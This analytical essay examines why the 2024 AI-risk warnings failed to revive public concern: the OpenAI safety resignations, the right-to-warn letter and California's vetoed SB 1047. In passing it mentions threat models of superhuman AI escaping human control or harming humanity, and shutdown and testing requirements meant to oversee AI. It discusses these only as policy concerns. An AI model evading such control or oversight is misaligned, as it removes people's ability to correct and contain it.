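Six of the nine articles led with company conflict and one with the danger of AI. The count of six depends partly on a broad definition of company conflict. Only Goldman's article names Altman in the headline or first paragraph, and only the Business Insider and Bloomberg articles mention equity there. The other three of the six are about silenced staff, a bitter departure and leaders on the defensive. Two reports outside the nine also led with company conflict. Gizmodo opened with Altman's apology and the documents that cast doubt on it, and the second Vox article opened with the threat to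 vested equity.

The word "safety" appears in four of the nine headlines, but at a technology company it can mean almost anything. A headline has no room to explain that Leike's team worked on the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI, so readers had to know already what he feared. The Associated Press photo caption in the Manila Bulletin described Leike as complaining that "product safety" had slipped, a phrase that could also refer to faults in a household appliance.

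Nine articles, three of them from Fortune, are too few to describe the coverage as a whole, and they were not chosen at random. More importantly, it would take a matching count from spring 2023 to tell whether coverage then was any different. One contrast is DW's headline on Hinton's departure from Google, which described him as voicing "fears about the field" and not about his employer.

### Leike's larger warning

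Several of these articles described the danger lower in the text. Kahn wrote that, by OpenAI's own account, superintelligence might try to "kill or enslave people". Piper quoted the superalignment team's recruitment page on the possibility of human extinction. Axios gave a short history of "doomsday fears" in AI, followed by the critics' reply that such scenarios flatter AI researchers and distract from discrimination, scams and lost jobs. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, conceded that in November 2023 it was "perhaps possible" to see the board's fight with Altman as "pure corporate politics" that could happen at any company. Its article implied that the new departures had made this view harder to hold.

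Journalists reported the warning but put it below the company news, and the insiders had given them good reason to. Most of Leike's thread was about OpenAI's priorities, its culture and his team's share of computing power, and it ended with a message to his former colleagues. Sutskever, the better known of the two, vouched for the company as he left. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who announced her resignation on 22 May, complained that technology companies can weaken people who raise concerns by sowing division among them. Anyone who blames the press for turning a warning about humanity into a story about one company has to explain why the people who resigned talked so much about OpenAI.

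Goldman's article was accurate, but it narrowed the stakes to business. It warned that trouble at OpenAI might have "big ripple effects" on Microsoft, whose products relied on OpenAI's models, and on the many start-ups that had built on them. An analyst wondered whether OpenAI could "implode". That was a natural question for a business magazine, but it made OpenAI's weakness the concern, whereas Leike was worried about what OpenAI might succeed in building.

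The explanation also covers only part of what happened in 2024. It fits the resignations, the exit agreements and, to some extent, the right-to-warn letter, since most of its signatories came from OpenAI. But Newsom's veto concerned a law for every developer of the largest models, and Hinton had never worked for OpenAI. Neither case was an internal dispute, and neither revived concern about AI risk. The coverage in May also cannot explain why the fear of extinction had already been falling for a year.

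### The departures after May

OpenAI's safety researchers kept leaving after the company withdrew the exit terms, so the summer of 2024 is a useful test of whether the contract dispute had drawn attention away from the safety question. If it had, the safety question should have received more attention once the dispute ended.

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a count that Kokotajlo gave Fortune in August: of about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI, around 16 remained. Those who had left included OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Kokotajlo said that nobody had coordinated the exits, and that people were "sort of individually giving up" as the company concentrated on products. He could not speak for all of them, but suspected they shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish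 research about the risks. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about risks was crucial.

The count came from one former employee, who had quit in April, so it may be off by a few people. Still, losing almost half of such a group is arguably more serious news than losing its two leaders, and Goldman explained in the article that some researchers fear an existential threat. The news seems to have drawn much less notice than the events of May, and concern about extinction was no higher in YouGov's December poll than in March.

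This counts against the narrow explanation that the exit agreements distracted people from a warning they would otherwise have heeded. Once the agreements were no longer an issue, people paid less attention to the safety researchers. The quarrels in May may even have drawn attention to the warnings, since Leike's thread appeared in a week when journalists were already watching OpenAI closely. The researchers who left over the summer went one at a time, and their departures involved no feud, leaked document or film star.

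A broader version of this view survives, which holds that every development, including the August count, was a fact about OpenAI's staff, whether or not it involved their contracts. Goldman's August headline was about an "exodus" from a company, and the obvious response was for the company to appoint somebody. OpenAI responded in this way several times. It set up a safety and security committee in May, and in August it put Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, on its board. In September Altman announced a "mission alignment" team to promote the company's aim of benefiting humanity. OpenAI later broke up that team as well and moved its seven members to other jobs, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

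## The view that insiders asked for protection but showed the public no danger

One explanation for why the right-to-warn letter of 4 June did not revive concern about AI risk is that its signatories asked for the freedom to disclose dangers but did not disclose any. The letter was a planned appeal to the public, whereas the safety researchers' exits from OpenAI were, according to Kokotajlo, uncoordinated. The letter's organisers had a website, a press address and a lawyer, and The New York Times ran their story the same day. The letter also mentioned human extinction. If the warning in May failed because news about the company drew attention away from it, the letter should have had more effect.

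### What the signatories wrote

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* opens with its signatories' belief in the technology's benefits, then covers the risks in a single sentence. The risks range from deeper inequality to manipulation and misinformation to a loss of control over autonomous AI systems that could end in human extinction. The letter does not describe how any of them would come about.

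*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* relies on other people's acknowledgements of the risks. Its nine footnotes quote statements that were already public, three from AI companies, three from governments and three from experts and campaigners, including the 2023 extinction statement. The first is OpenAI's promise to "operate as if these risks are existential".

Most of the letter is about information. AI companies know a great deal that outsiders do not about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. They have only weak duties to share this with governments, the signatories wrote, and none to share it with civil society. Until governments oversee the companies properly, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, and confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking. The signatories therefore asked the companies to commit to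 four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with a person's vested equity.
2. The company will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. The company will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well, provided that they protect trade secrets.
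4. The company will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should try it first. Until then they should remain free to go to the public.

Seven of the 13 signatories gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had all left OpenAI. Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked there. The other six signed anonymously, four as current OpenAI employees and two as former ones. The eminent computer scientists Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

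Nanda was the only person who signed openly while working at an AI company, and he said he had no warning to give about his current or former employers. In his explanation, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *OpenAI #8*, he said he signed because he thought any company trying to build AGI had to prove itself worthy of public trust, and because he wanted to make clear that the letter was not only about OpenAI.

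The fourth principle caused the most argument. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that it would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement, and that product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues did bring her into launch discussions, knowing that she might object. Achiam also wrote that people at AI companies had always been free to worry aloud about AI destroying humanity, as long as they did not share confidential information. If that is right, the insiders could repeat a general fear that the public had been hearing for a year, but could not share whatever would have been new.

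### Conduct that is dangerous but legal

Whistleblower laws mostly protect workers who report illegal acts. In 2024 the United States had no general law that set safety standards for AI models, so an employee who saw a company release a poorly tested model might have had no illegal act to report.

Hilton gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for testing models for catastrophic risks. He thought the rules thorough but worried that commercial pressure would leave staff too little time to apply them. If OpenAI broke the rules, it would be breaking a promise but possibly no law. An employee who noticed could complain only to OpenAI, and one who went to the press could face dismissal and a claim for damages.

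At least one lawyer saw a narrower gap in legal protection. Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024) reported whistleblower attorney Stephen Kohn's view that employees in about 45 states, including California, can raise some concerns with the authorities even when nobody has broken a law. Kohn pointed to "public policy exceptions", which limit an American employer's usual freedom to dismiss staff for almost any reason. He thought these exceptions should protect an AI developer with a valid concern about a catastrophe.

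Kohn may be right, in which case the signatories overstated their problem. But he was talking about reports to the authorities, and a court applies the exception after someone has lost a job, so it offers little reassurance to an employee deciding whether to call a reporter.

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented the group without charge, told Gazetteer SF that Kokotajlo was free to talk because California treats vested options as wages that a company cannot take back. But his clients, by then 15 former OpenAI employees, feared that they would be liable if they spoke, and Lessig would not say how much risk Kokotajlo was taking.

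### Why the charges felt thin

Technology journalist Casey Newton criticized the letter on the day it appeared, in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. He wrote that anyone who wanted "jaw-dropping allegations" would probably be disappointed. He argued that people who sign such letters do not connect their general fears to the products their companies make, and have little to say about what safe development would involve. But he thought the signatories should be free to speak, and he accepted that confidentiality might be why their charges felt "so thin".

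He also predicted that the letter would work as a Rorschach test, in which people see what is already on their minds. Readers who feared AI would take it as confirmation, and those who did not would see more prophecy without evidence. A letter read that way changes few opinions, which fits the flat polls of 2024.

The letter's own argument made the lack of evidence more noticeable. The scientists who signed the 2023 extinction statement offered their judgement as experts, but the 2024 signatories wrote that companies were holding back important information, and a reader naturally wants to know what it is. In Bennett and Hudgins's PBS NewsHour segment, broadcast the day after the letter, the presenter Geoff Bennett read out the phrase about human extinction and asked, to laughter, "What do these folks know that we don't?" His guest, the NPR reporter Bobby Allyn, had interviewed a signatory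 that day but did not report any secret information. He described the fear of extinction as a theoretical exercise about killer robots and turned to deepfakes and misinformation, which he called the real risks.

The right-to-warn letter also gave the public nothing to do. Juliette Powell, who studies employee protests at New York University, told TechRepublic that open letters from employees "don't amount to much without the support of the public". She suggested pressing company boards or withholding investment instead. The 2023 pause letter was also addressed to AI companies, but it was easier for people to have an opinion on whether to stop training AI for six months than on a verifiably anonymous reporting process.

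The pause letter, the extinction statement and Hinton's departure from Google alarmed people in 2023, though they contained no inside evidence either. The lack of such evidence therefore cannot explain the weaker reaction in 2024 unless something else had also changed.

A defender could reply that in the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old and GPT-4 was newer still, people could see for themselves that the technology had leapt forward. By June 2024 they had lived with chatbots for a year and a half. Newton wrote that the harms so far had been "funnier than they have been terrifying". He also told Kokotajlo, on The New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, that ordinary people who use ChatGPT have trouble seeing how it will end the world. If so, a warning in 2024 needed evidence that one in 2023 did not. That is plausible, but it attributes the weak public response more to growing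 familiarity with AI than to the letter's contents.

### What Frances Haugen had

Newton compared the signatories with Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who became a whistleblower in 2021 and whom Lessig had also advised. Haugen also accused her company of putting profit before safety, and her accusation dominated the news for weeks.

Haugen had copied many internal documents. The Wall Street Journal based a series of articles on them, including one about Facebook's own research into how Instagram affected teenage girls. Readers could see what the company's researchers had found without having to trust Haugen's judgement. The documents also identified victims whom parents could recognise, and they let journalists compare what Facebook knew privately with what it said publicly.

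Kokotajlo and his colleagues would have struggled to produce similar evidence even with access to every file at OpenAI. Facebook's researchers were studying harm to people who already used its products, whereas the letter's signatories were most afraid of systems that nobody had built. A document can show that a company skipped a test or ignored a warning, but not that a future model will escape control.

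OpenAI had already said publicly that its work might be catastrophic, and the signatories quoted it in their first footnote, so finding that it privately thought the same would not have been a scandal. Much of Haugen's effect came from the gap between Facebook's private findings and its public assurances, and on extinction there was a much smaller gap to expose at OpenAI.

When Vox published OpenAI's exit papers in 2024, the company withdrew the terms the next day. No other disclosure that year got such a quick result. But the papers covered only contracts and gave no evidence about whether AI was dangerous.

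Facebook's staff sign confidentiality agreements too, and Haugen disclosed the documents anyway. So a duty of confidentiality makes disclosure risky but not impossible, and the risk is easier to justify when the documents show harm to children than when they show that a company is hurrying.

### What the signatories claimed elsewhere

Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, also made one specific allegation in a New York Times story, which NZ Herald republished. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. In 2022, Kokotajlo said, Microsoft quietly tested a new version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4, then unreleased. He had heard that Microsoft did this without the board's approval. The board learned of the tests after reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users,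 and did nothing to stop a wider release.

Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, said that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. Readers in June 2024 therefore had only Kokotajlo's second-hand account and Microsoft's denial. Later reporting supported Kokotajlo. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book on OpenAI by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insider accounts. It says OpenAI's old board distrusted Altman partly because he did not tell them Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval.

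The allegation was probably true but not very alarming. It was about a missing approval for a search engine 18 months earlier, and the worst consequence Kokotajlo mentioned was that Bing had acted strangely.

Kokotajlo's larger claims were far more frightening, but no documents supported them. His job at OpenAI had included forecasting AI progress, and he put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50% and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. On *Hard Fork* he called it "tricky" to give details about OpenAI because he was still bound by its confidentiality agreements. He also said that nobody needs OpenAI's secrets to understand the danger, since the evidence is public. If so, it was odd to centre the campaign on a right to reveal secrets, unless that right was meant for secrets that did not exist yet.

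Saunders said something close to that in a long conversation in the summer of 2024, which Marcus recounts in *Scoop*. He said that current AI was not all that scary but that future AI might be, and that nobody was prepared for it. He was not worried about any particular product that OpenAI was about to release, and could not have discussed one anyway. He feared that a single chief executive could release a truly dangerous model over the objections of everyone else in the company. Futurism's *Safety Theater* quotes a podcast in which he compared OpenAI to the Titanic, a ship with too few lifeboats. The comparison fits his argument, because a passenger who complained about lifeboats the day before the ship hit the iceberg could have pointed only to how few there were.

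The closest thing to such a count came from journalists in July. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet the May launch date. The testing was the first big trial of its Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter described the pressure anonymously. One said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

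A member of OpenAI's preparedness team replied that a week had been enough, that the testers had rehearsed for weeks beforehand, and that OpenAI would have launched an earlier, already tested version if the results had been alarming. But the team member conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it. A spokeswoman denied that the company had cut corners.

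This was almost exactly the situation Hilton had described in June, and it shows how little alarm such a disclosure can cause. Even the employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) presented the safety scorecard on 8 August, almost three months after the launch, under a rule that the company could deploy only models rated "medium" risk or lower. The rushed tests should worry anyone who cares about how companies will test much stronger models, but most people were using GPT-4o by then and could see that nothing terrible had happened.

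Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was not among the letter's named signatories, worked on the superalignment team until OpenAI fired him in April. According to thezvi's summary of his account on a podcast, he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI's defences against espionage were poor, and sent it to the board after a major security incident. The personnel department gave him an official warning. OpenAI later fired him for leaking because he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers. He said he had removed anything confidential from the document, and that he was told the memo was why he was fired rather than warned again. OpenAI had not responded publicly more than a week later, so this is one side of the dispute.

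If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, it is strong evidence for the letter's main claim, because he took a concrete problem to the board and lost his job. But the problem was foreign spies stealing OpenAI's technology, and a reader could take that as a reason to build AI faster and guard it better. On the day the letter came out, he published a 165-page paper on the path from GPT-4 to superintelligence. Newton preferred it to the letter because it gave a fuller view of the problem, but noted that its hypotheses could not yet be tested.

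### How the press and OpenAI responded

The press reported the extinction warning more prominently in June than it had in May. Tom's Guide put the warning in its headline, *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*. VentureBeat did too, although its article went on to place the letter in OpenAI's "ongoing period of turbulence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) opened instead with the demands for transparency and whistleblower protection, and gave unresolved concerns over "accuracy, safety and fairness" as the reason the story mattered. The New York Times opened with a culture of "recklessness and secrecy" at OpenAI.

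Many people saw the word "extinction" in a headline or heard it on television, but the coverage told them nothing about the danger that they had not heard the year before. This suggests that the letter's contents, and not just the way journalists covered it, help explain why it failed to revive concern.

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied briefly. Her comments about safety and debate were much the same as the company's in August, and she added that staff could already use an anonymous integrity hotline. Google declined to comment. Microsoft gave the only detailed denial in the coverage, about the tests in India, which were also the subject of the only specific allegation. OpenAI had little to deny, so it could agree with the signatories about debate and point to a hotline, which sounds like what they had requested. A company's own hotline falls well short of the second principle,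 which includes an independent organisation and access to regulators, but few news reports had room to explain the difference.

General news outlets seem to have covered the letter for about a week. The New York Times, Axios and Platformer reported it on 4 June and PBS on 5 June. By 7 June the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, had discussed it on its podcast in *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety* (2024). After that the discussion moved to specialists. Frazier, Lessig and Patja (2024) discussed it for Lawfare's listeners on 25 June in *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers*. The Washington Post mentioned the letter in July, calling it "cryptic". These dates show who was still interested and when, but a daily count of articles would be a better measure of coverage.

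Interest in the exit agreements had faded just as quickly. Lessig attributed this to Altman's apology and the return of Kokotajlo's equity, while thezvi thought people simply "focus elsewhere after a few days".

### Nothing to show, or not free to show it

Outsiders cannot tell whether the signatories had no alarming evidence or had some they were not allowed to share. If they had none, better legal protection would not have changed the public reaction in 2024. If they had evidence but could not share it, confidentiality agreements may have prevented a second wave of concern.

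The signatories' own remarks are one piece of evidence that they were not holding back a specific danger. Nanda said that he had nothing to warn about, Saunders that no particular product worried him, and Kokotajlo that the case rested on public facts. These remarks deserve some weight because people campaigning for a right to disclose had good reason to hint at something worse. Kantrowitz (2024), in *AI Employees Should Have a "Right To Warn" About Looming Trouble*, reached the same conclusion by the end of June, writing that the departures were not due to "some secret, unsafe breakthrough" but to unease that OpenAI might overlook future dangers.

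Later disclosures are a better test, since reporters, authors and former directors did not all face the same constraints. Hagey's book added accounts of missed approvals and a board that distrusted Altman. In June 2025, *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) described a further collection of material about Altman's leadership and safety failures inside the company. These disclosures support the insiders' complaint that OpenAI was careless and not always candid, but none reveals a dangerous system that the company was hiding in the spring of 2024.

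In 2026, AI companies themselves disclosed striking evidence of danger. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had stopped testing its AI on cybersecurity problems after disclosing breaches, and that OpenAI was delaying a model called Astra for fear of what hackers could do with it. Those systems did not exist two years earlier, so they are not evidence of what the signatories knew. But they suggest that insiders in 2024 were describing a danger that had not yet produced much that anyone could photograph or leak.

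The insiders probably had some evidence that they could not share of broken promises and hurried tests, but little or no evidence that would have frightened the public. The main doubt concerns the four anonymous signatories who still worked at OpenAI. They had the most recent knowledge and the most to lose, and the letter did not give their reasons.

A protected channel would have given a more direct answer, because officials could have counted what employees reported once it was safe. Saunders told Marcus that this was among the best reasons to pass SB 1047. OpenAI had relaxed its rules on criticism, but confidentiality still covered much of what a future whistleblower might need to reveal. The bill, which OpenAI opposed, would have let employees take that information to California's attorney general.

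## The view that industry opposition or advocates' overreach defeated the warnings

SB 1047 was the only one of the five warnings to face organised opposition. Technology companies, investors and several members of Congress campaigned against the bill through the summer of 2024, and Newsom vetoed it. Some observers think the same forces defeated the other warnings too, because the people with the money wanted AI to be seen as useful and profitable. Others blame AI safety advocates, who they say exaggerated the danger in 2023, demanded heavy-handed laws and had lost their credibility by 2024.

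Industry opposition and advocates' overreach are rival explanations for the same backlash. SB 1047 is the best case for comparing them because the fight over it left a public record of drafts, letters, votes and competing polls.

### Two accounts and a milder one

The industry account appeared the week Sutskever resigned. Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* divided the people arguing about AI into three camps: "doomers," who feared that AI might escape human control and destroy humanity; ethicists, who warned that it would spread lies and entrench discrimination; and accelerationists, who thought its benefits would be so vast that slowing it down would be a crime. Axios argued that the accelerationists had won: "They control much of the industry's money, and they have taken its wheel." Altman could still sound cautious, it argued, but he acted like an accelerationist, and every competitor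 had adopted his belief that companies should release AI quickly and let society adapt. "Doomer" is usually an insult, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found industry-backed campaign groups still using it against safety advocates two years later.

Accelerationists could win the fight inside the companies without changing anyone's mind outside them. According to Axios, doomsday scenarios looked "increasingly far-fetched" to members of the public who had got used to the limits and frustrations of their AI tools. They could have come to that view without any opposition from industry.

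Weiss-Blatt, the critic who had called 2023 a year of panic, gave the opposite account in Techdirt's *2024*, blaming the advocates for the backlash. Weiss-Blatt argued that they had frightened people and used the fear to ask for strict rules, and that the politicians who listened came to regret it. The article collected some of the most extreme statements of 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for many years, urged a willingness to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Tegmark predicted that humans would be gone "in the not-too-distant future".

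Weiss-Blatt also listed what campaigners had asked governments to do. Several of their proposals set a limit on the computing power used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations:

- The Center for AI Safety had proposed a ban on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, above 10^23 operations. That would have banned Llama 2, which Meta had already released.
- The Future of Life Institute wanted stringent rules above 10^25 operations, and expected them to apply to fewer than 10 existing systems.
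- Gladstone AI, a company that wrote a report for the US government, suggested that releasing powerful models without permission could be grounds for jail.
- A plan called "Narrow Path" asked for a pause of 20 years. The 2023 open letter had asked for six months.

Weiss-Blatt is right that campaigners made these statements and proposals, but it is less certain that they led to the backlash. The two main examples are SB 1047 and the European Union's AI Act. The Act's lead author, Gabriele Mazzini, admitted that "the regulatory bar maybe has been set too high", but he was complaining that the Act reached too widely and left companies uncertain about the law, not expressing regret at having believed in doomsday.

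Air Street Press, an investment firm's newsletter, gave a milder explanation in *Vibe shifts*, arguing that the debate had cooled partly because "Team Safety got a lot of what they wanted". Britain had built a government institute for AI safety, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were submitting their most powerful models to it or to its American counterpart before release. Companies that had once employed few safety researchers were publishing a great deal of safety research, much of it not very frightening. Many predicted dangers had also failed to appear. Deepfakes had not wrecked elections, and AI agents were too brittle for more sophisticated misuse. That was a fair description when Air Street wrote it, around the end of 2024, but it is no longer true in 2026.

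Air Street's account explains why people who had signed letters in 2023 might have felt less urgency a year later, but it fits the insiders less well. Leike and Kokotajlo complained about how OpenAI set its priorities, and an outside institute that tests finished models does little to change that.

### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and the legislature passed the final version at the end of August. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered any model that a developer made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, while the dollar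 amounts would have risen only with inflation. According to The American Prospect, no known model was estimated to have cost $100 million to train when the legislature voted, so the bill was aimed at the next generation of models.

The duties on developers followed the life of a model:

- Before training it, the developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under its own control, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for dangers and when it would shut the model down. The developer also had to publish a version of it with secrets removed.
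- Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model.
- After that, the developer had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, have a senior executive sign a yearly statement of compliance, and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

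"Critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included the same scale of death or damage from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other harms of comparable severity. Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

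If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could fine the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum fines would be $10 million and then $30 million. The bill also let employees tell the attorney general about an unreasonable risk of critical harm whether or not their company had broken a law, which addressed the difference between dangerous and illegal conduct that Hilton had described in June.

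The bill was modest compared with the proposals on Weiss-Blatt's list. It did not require a pause or a licence, and its threshold was ten times higher than the Future of Life Institute's and a thousand times higher than the one the Center for AI Safety had once proposed. The Center's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, so at least one group on the list had moved a long way towards its critics.

The best evidence of overreach in SB 1047 is that earlier drafts went further. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary that mostly defended the bill, conceded that the May draft had real problems. It kept developers liable for their models however much others later altered them, and it required them to submit documents under penalty of perjury, which some feared an ambitious prosecutor could abuse. The legislature fixed these problems. At Anthropic's request,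 it also made a much bigger change, allowing the attorney general to sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent, and no longer over careless practices beforehand. Brookings judged that this greatly reduced the bill's power to protect people.

### Supporters and opponents

About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement for the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Hinton and Leike were among them. The signatories wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and that companies could feasibly test for these risks. Leike's thread in May had mostly been about OpenAI, but this statement covered the whole industry and supported a specific law, which critics had found missing from the insiders' earlier warnings.

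The bill's other supporters included Musk, who called his endorsement a "tough call", more than 125 people in the entertainment business, who signed a letter to Newsom, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. The union was mainly worried about harm that AI was already doing, and a spokesperson said in the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) that "the dangers of AI are already being experienced". Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic declined to explicitly support or oppose the final version, although its letter to Newsom said the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

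OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up programme Y Combinator opposed the bill, as did the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and eight other Democrats from California's delegation in Congress. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, set out the main objection in a joint letter. It acknowledged that supporters had amended the bill in good faith, but said the bill still "regulates model development instead of misuse". It is reasonable to think that a person who uses a tool to attack a power grid should answer for it, and not the company that made the tool. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, replied that this reasoning fails in the cases the bill was meant to address, because California can regulate a company that releases a model, but terrorists who adapt the model to make a weapon are unlikely to obey the state's rules.

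Other objections were wrong about the text. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto on 6 September and complained of "unrealistic guarantees". By then the bill required only "reasonable care", a standard with centuries of precedent, and even the earlier wording had said that it did not mean full certainty. Brookings found similar errors in other claims. Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers might go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, although perjury requires knowingly lying. Andreessen Horowitz wrongly said the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of cost. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford AI researcher, argued that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, since developers cannot switch off models that other people have downloaded. Brookings was more lenient about this claim because the June text had been ambiguous. The final version made clear that the duty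 applied only to models under the developer's control.

If exaggeration discredits a campaign, it ought to have discredited the bill's opponents too. They exaggerated a good deal, and they won.

Lobbying against the bill was intense. The American Prospect, which was sympathetic to the bill, reported that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom, and that Y Combinator lobbied formally in California for the first time. It calculated that AI companies, their investors and software companies, including their employees, had given $4.2 million to three of the Democrats in Congress who opposed the bill. That was nearly half of what the three had received from their biggest career donors. But all three represent parts of Silicon Valley, so they would probably have received technology money and listened to technology companies whatever was in the bill.

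The industry campaign against the bill seems to have worked to some extent. On 21 May, a week after Sutskever and Leike resigned, the state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, with seven members not voting. On 29 August it passed the amended bill by 30 to 9. Opposition grew even though the legislature had weakened the bill in between. Overreach by advocates does not easily explain this, because the stronger version in May gave senators more reason to object.

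### Two sets of polls

Both sides claimed that Californians agreed with them. The numbers were so far apart that the polls are mostly informative about wording.

| Poll in 2024 | Who was behind it | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a sponsor of the bill | 77% | – |
| July | AI Policy Institute | 59% | – |
| Early August | AI Policy Institute | 65% | – |
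| 9–12 August | Bold Decision; the California Chamber of Commerce promoted it | 28% | 46% |
| Late August | AI Policy Institute | 70% | – |
| 13–14 September | AI Policy Institute with a critic of the bill | 62% | 25% |

The poll that the Chamber promoted differs from the others. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full wording. According to the question, the bill would require "small startup companies" to pay possibly tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". The question gave no argument for the bill and did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or safety. The previous question included the statement that AI might bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. Wiener called it a "push poll", a poll designed to change opinions instead of measuring them. The Chamber replied that the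 wording came directly from the bill. That is hard to accept, since the bill counted a company as a developer only if it spent more than $100 million on training a model, or more than $10 million on fine-tuning somebody else's covered model.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) favours regulation, so its polls needed checking too. It wrote the questions for its September survey with Dean Ball, a George Mason University researcher who was sceptical of the bill. The questions gave arguments from both sides. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported that 62% of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill, as did 53% of Republicans. This is the most trustworthy of the six polls because Ball helped to write the questions.

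The bill's lead in the same poll shrank in later questions. It led by 37 points on the first question. After people heard more arguments from both sides, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents, a lead of 26 points. After they heard who was on each side, including Pelosi and the mayor of San Francisco among the critics, the lead fell to 15 points. The questions differed, so the three leads are not strictly comparable, but the trend suggests that the opponents could have won over part of the public if more people had heard them.

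In its July poll, AIPI (2024) told respondents that opponents accused the bill's supporters of "fear mongering", and 59% still favoured the bill. One sentence in a survey has much less influence than a year of bad publicity, and nobody asked a second group the same question without the phrase. But if Californians had grown tired of alarming talk about AI in 2023, support should have been lower after that reminder.

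All these polls are limited because they describe a bill to people who may never have heard of it and then ask for an opinion. AIPI wrote in its September announcement that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics". Voters who approve of a bill when a pollster explains it may not notice its veto. Newsom could therefore disappoint them with little political risk, while the companies and investors opposed to the bill were paying close attention.

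### Newsom's reasons

Newsom gave three main reasons in his veto message. He said the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it regulated models by size and cost, when smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He also argued that rules should rest on "empirical evidence and science".

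But Newsom did not accuse the bill's supporters of making the danger up. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that "there's no problem here to solve". If advocates had discredited themselves in Sacramento, he would probably have distanced himself from them in the veto message. Weiss-Blatt can fairly point to Newsom's demand for evidence. Before the veto, Newsom told a technology conference that he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which hypothetical, according to Bloomberg (2024). But this doesn't show that campaigners had exaggerated, because a politician might also ask for evidence when companies have asked him to wait.

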